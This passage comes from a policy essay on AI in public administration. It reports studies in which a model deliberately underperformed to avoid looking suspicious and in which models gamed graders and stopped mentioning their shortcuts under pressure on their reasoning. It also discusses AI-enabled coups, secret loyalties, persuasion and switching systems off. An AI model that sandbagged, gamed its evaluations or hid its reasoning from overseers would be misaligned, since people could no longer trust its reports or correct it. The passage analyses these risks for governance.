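| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended largely on its prediction of what would score well. A benefits agency that graded its AI on how many cases it closed might get a system that closes cases it should investigate. The experiment used an older model without the safety training that released models receive, so the percentages can't be used to predict how a government's system would behave. The increase is still a concern because developers now do much more of the kind of training that produced it.

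Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic in which a model obtained the correct answers to a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Soviet factory directors similarly took care never to exceed the plan by too much.

Researchers can copy an AI system and give the copies opposite beliefs, which nobody can do with hospital managers. This advantage may not last, because some of the models reasoned that they were taking a test and chose what the user wanted, expecting graders to reward it.

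Penalising a model for admitting to shortcuts can make matters worse. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model on a training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning. Training could therefore discourage the model from mentioning shortcuts. The model used 61% fewer words associated with cheating, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

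This was a small run and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so pressure on the reasoning is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in this run. A ministry that penalized its AI agents for what they wrote in their logs could end up with cleaner logs and more hidden shortcuts. It would do better to read the logs and correct the task that invited the shortcut, without scoring the logs themselves.

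### Officials who protect turf and officials who refuse orders

AI staff would have no budget or promotion to defend, so they should share data more readily than Soviet ministries did. They could also translate data between departments that define "income" differently, which would remove one honest objection to sharing. But a human minister would still decide what to release. If a ministry trained its AI to score well on the ministry's own measures of success, the AI might even learn to withhold data because that improved its score.

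Some resistance by officials protects citizens. In September 1972 a White House lawyer gave the head of the US tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, and they agreed to do nothing.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse orders. Leaders who could replace these people with AI would need far less cooperation. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into an AI system before the government started using it.

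Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so with a 5% chance of refusal the order would succeed about 95% of the time. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. But even with three independent models, each with a 5% chance of vetoing the order, it would still succeed about 86% of the time.

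The calculation overstates human officials' resistance, since they watch one another and often obey. Australian government lawyers warned that Robodebt might be unlawful, but their colleagues launched it anyway. Developers might train a model to refuse unlawful orders 99% of the time, which would make it a better safeguard than many frightened employees. But anyone who could retrain the model could remove that safeguard from every office at once.

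AI would face the same problem as shared information systems, which stall when every department has a veto. A government can't easily keep the useful vetoes and abolish the rest, because officials give similar reasons for both. It could instead decide which orders need approval based on their consequences. AI could share addresses between agencies without approval, but a named official would have to approve any order to use force, stop a family's income or use records for a new purpose.

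A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI, because they would have few humans left to help control it. An AI with its own aims could then take power from them. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger that needs neither a coup nor a hostile AI. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. Each time AI takes over some of this work, the state needs people a little less, although each step may look sensible on its own. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. That assumption is doubtful, because people do interrupt technological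 projects. Britain dropped its compulsory digital identity for workers within four months of announcing it. But Australians fought Robodebt because they received letters demanding money, and nobody would be notified of a gradual loss of influence.

### Do people accept decisions by AI?

People seem to like what AI could do for public services, but they also feel it takes control away from them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some described human officials, and others described AI and its benefits. A third set described the benefits along with a drawback, such as decisions people couldn't challenge, reasoning nobody could inspect, or a government that could no longer manage without AI.

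Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel they were losing control. Adding any of the drawbacks reduced trust below the level for human officials. On a scale from 1 to 7, the feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a drawback wanted the government to use less AI.

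Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success" because efficient AI may win support early on and lose it as people learn more. The experiment supports the early gain better than the later loss. Each person read three short descriptions, one for each kind of decision, and nobody was given a reply to the drawbacks. Someone who had spent years waiting on a slow office run by people might care less about those drawbacks.

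Another experiment, in Germany in 2020, suggests that acceptance depends heavily on who makes the final decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that people found AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and that they consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions. The review also cites a global survey in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. The people most likely to introduce such systems may therefore overestimate how welcome the systems are. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed.

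AI might also help people accept decisions that go against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of a policy issue and displayed them alongside predicted support for the policy. All 181 participants in the experiment saw decisions they disagreed with, and those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate. However, the study was small, and a moving story could also make an unfair decision easier to accept.

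### Does persuaded agreement count as consent?

A government could try to create acceptance directly by using AI to persuade people, since AI is now more persuasive than most people, at least in writing. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with champion debaters who had researched the topics and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

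AI seems to win mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. People could hardly tell whether the claims were true, as their sense that the other side had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) show that persuasion is much harder when people choose the subject. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved by about 1 point, which could easily be chance. A single conversation that openly argued the case moved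 it by 21 points. For two in five people with the covert chatbot, the subject never came up.

This is reassuring about general-purpose chatbots but less so about a government's own assistant. People contact a benefits office to talk about benefits, so the subject comes up every time. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. The topics differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a hidden slant shifts opinions more when people have to discuss the subject.

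Elected governments have always tried to persuade people, so persuasion alone doesn't invalidate consent. Agreement seems to count as consent if people know who is persuading them, can get accurate information and hear the other side, and can refuse or later withdraw without losing something essential. The covert chatbot doesn't meet the first condition. A public assistant that made dozens of claims too fast for anyone to check might not meet the second, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

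When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone persuaded to link their medical and tax records might well have changed their mind by then, but the agencies would already have the data. A government could reduce this problem by asking for consent again after a few months and deleting the link if the person didn't give it.

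Persuasion can also remove information that the government needs. If an AI assistant talks people out of appealing, appeals fall whether or not decisions improve. An agency could test for this by giving independent advice to a random group of applicants. If they appealed more often than other applicants and won just as large a share of their appeals, the assistant was probably talking the others out of good claims.

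### Who can switch off, inherit or replace the system?

An election gives citizens little control over an AI administration if the winners can't change it. Suppose an agency has 2,000 caseworkers who each handle 100 cases a week, then brings in AI and keeps only 200 caseworkers. If a new government switched off the AI, the agency would fall behind by 180,000 cases a week. If hiring and training replacements took six months, the backlog would reach about 4.7 million. Ministers would probably leave a bad system running to avoid that. This is a practical concern because the United Arab Emirates plans to move half of government services to AI agents within two years. An agency can keep the option of switching off the AI by having people decide a random share of cases without it. The agency can also compare those decisions with the AI's.

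A newly elected government might find an AI administration easier to inherit than a human one, because it could change the instructions on its first day without waiting for officials who preferred the old policy. But a government that had taken power illegally could do the same, and it wouldn't have to win over anyone like Walters. One safeguard would be to require Parliament's approval for any change to the list of orders the AI must refuse, much as the Treasury needs Parliament's approval to overrule the Bank of England. A court would also need a practical way to stop the system, because a ruling like the one against SyRI achieves nothing if only the minister's supplier can shut the system down.

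A ministry may find it hard to replace one company's AI with another's, partly because it doesn't know enough about how they work. It could come to depend on a supplier much as New York's fire department depended on a siting model whose code nobody there still understood. Two models may also give different results for the same case, so a switch could change thousands of people's benefits without any change in the law. Before switching, the ministry could test both models on several thousand past cases that experienced staff had already checked. It should own those cases and keep some secret, or suppliers could train their models to pass the test.
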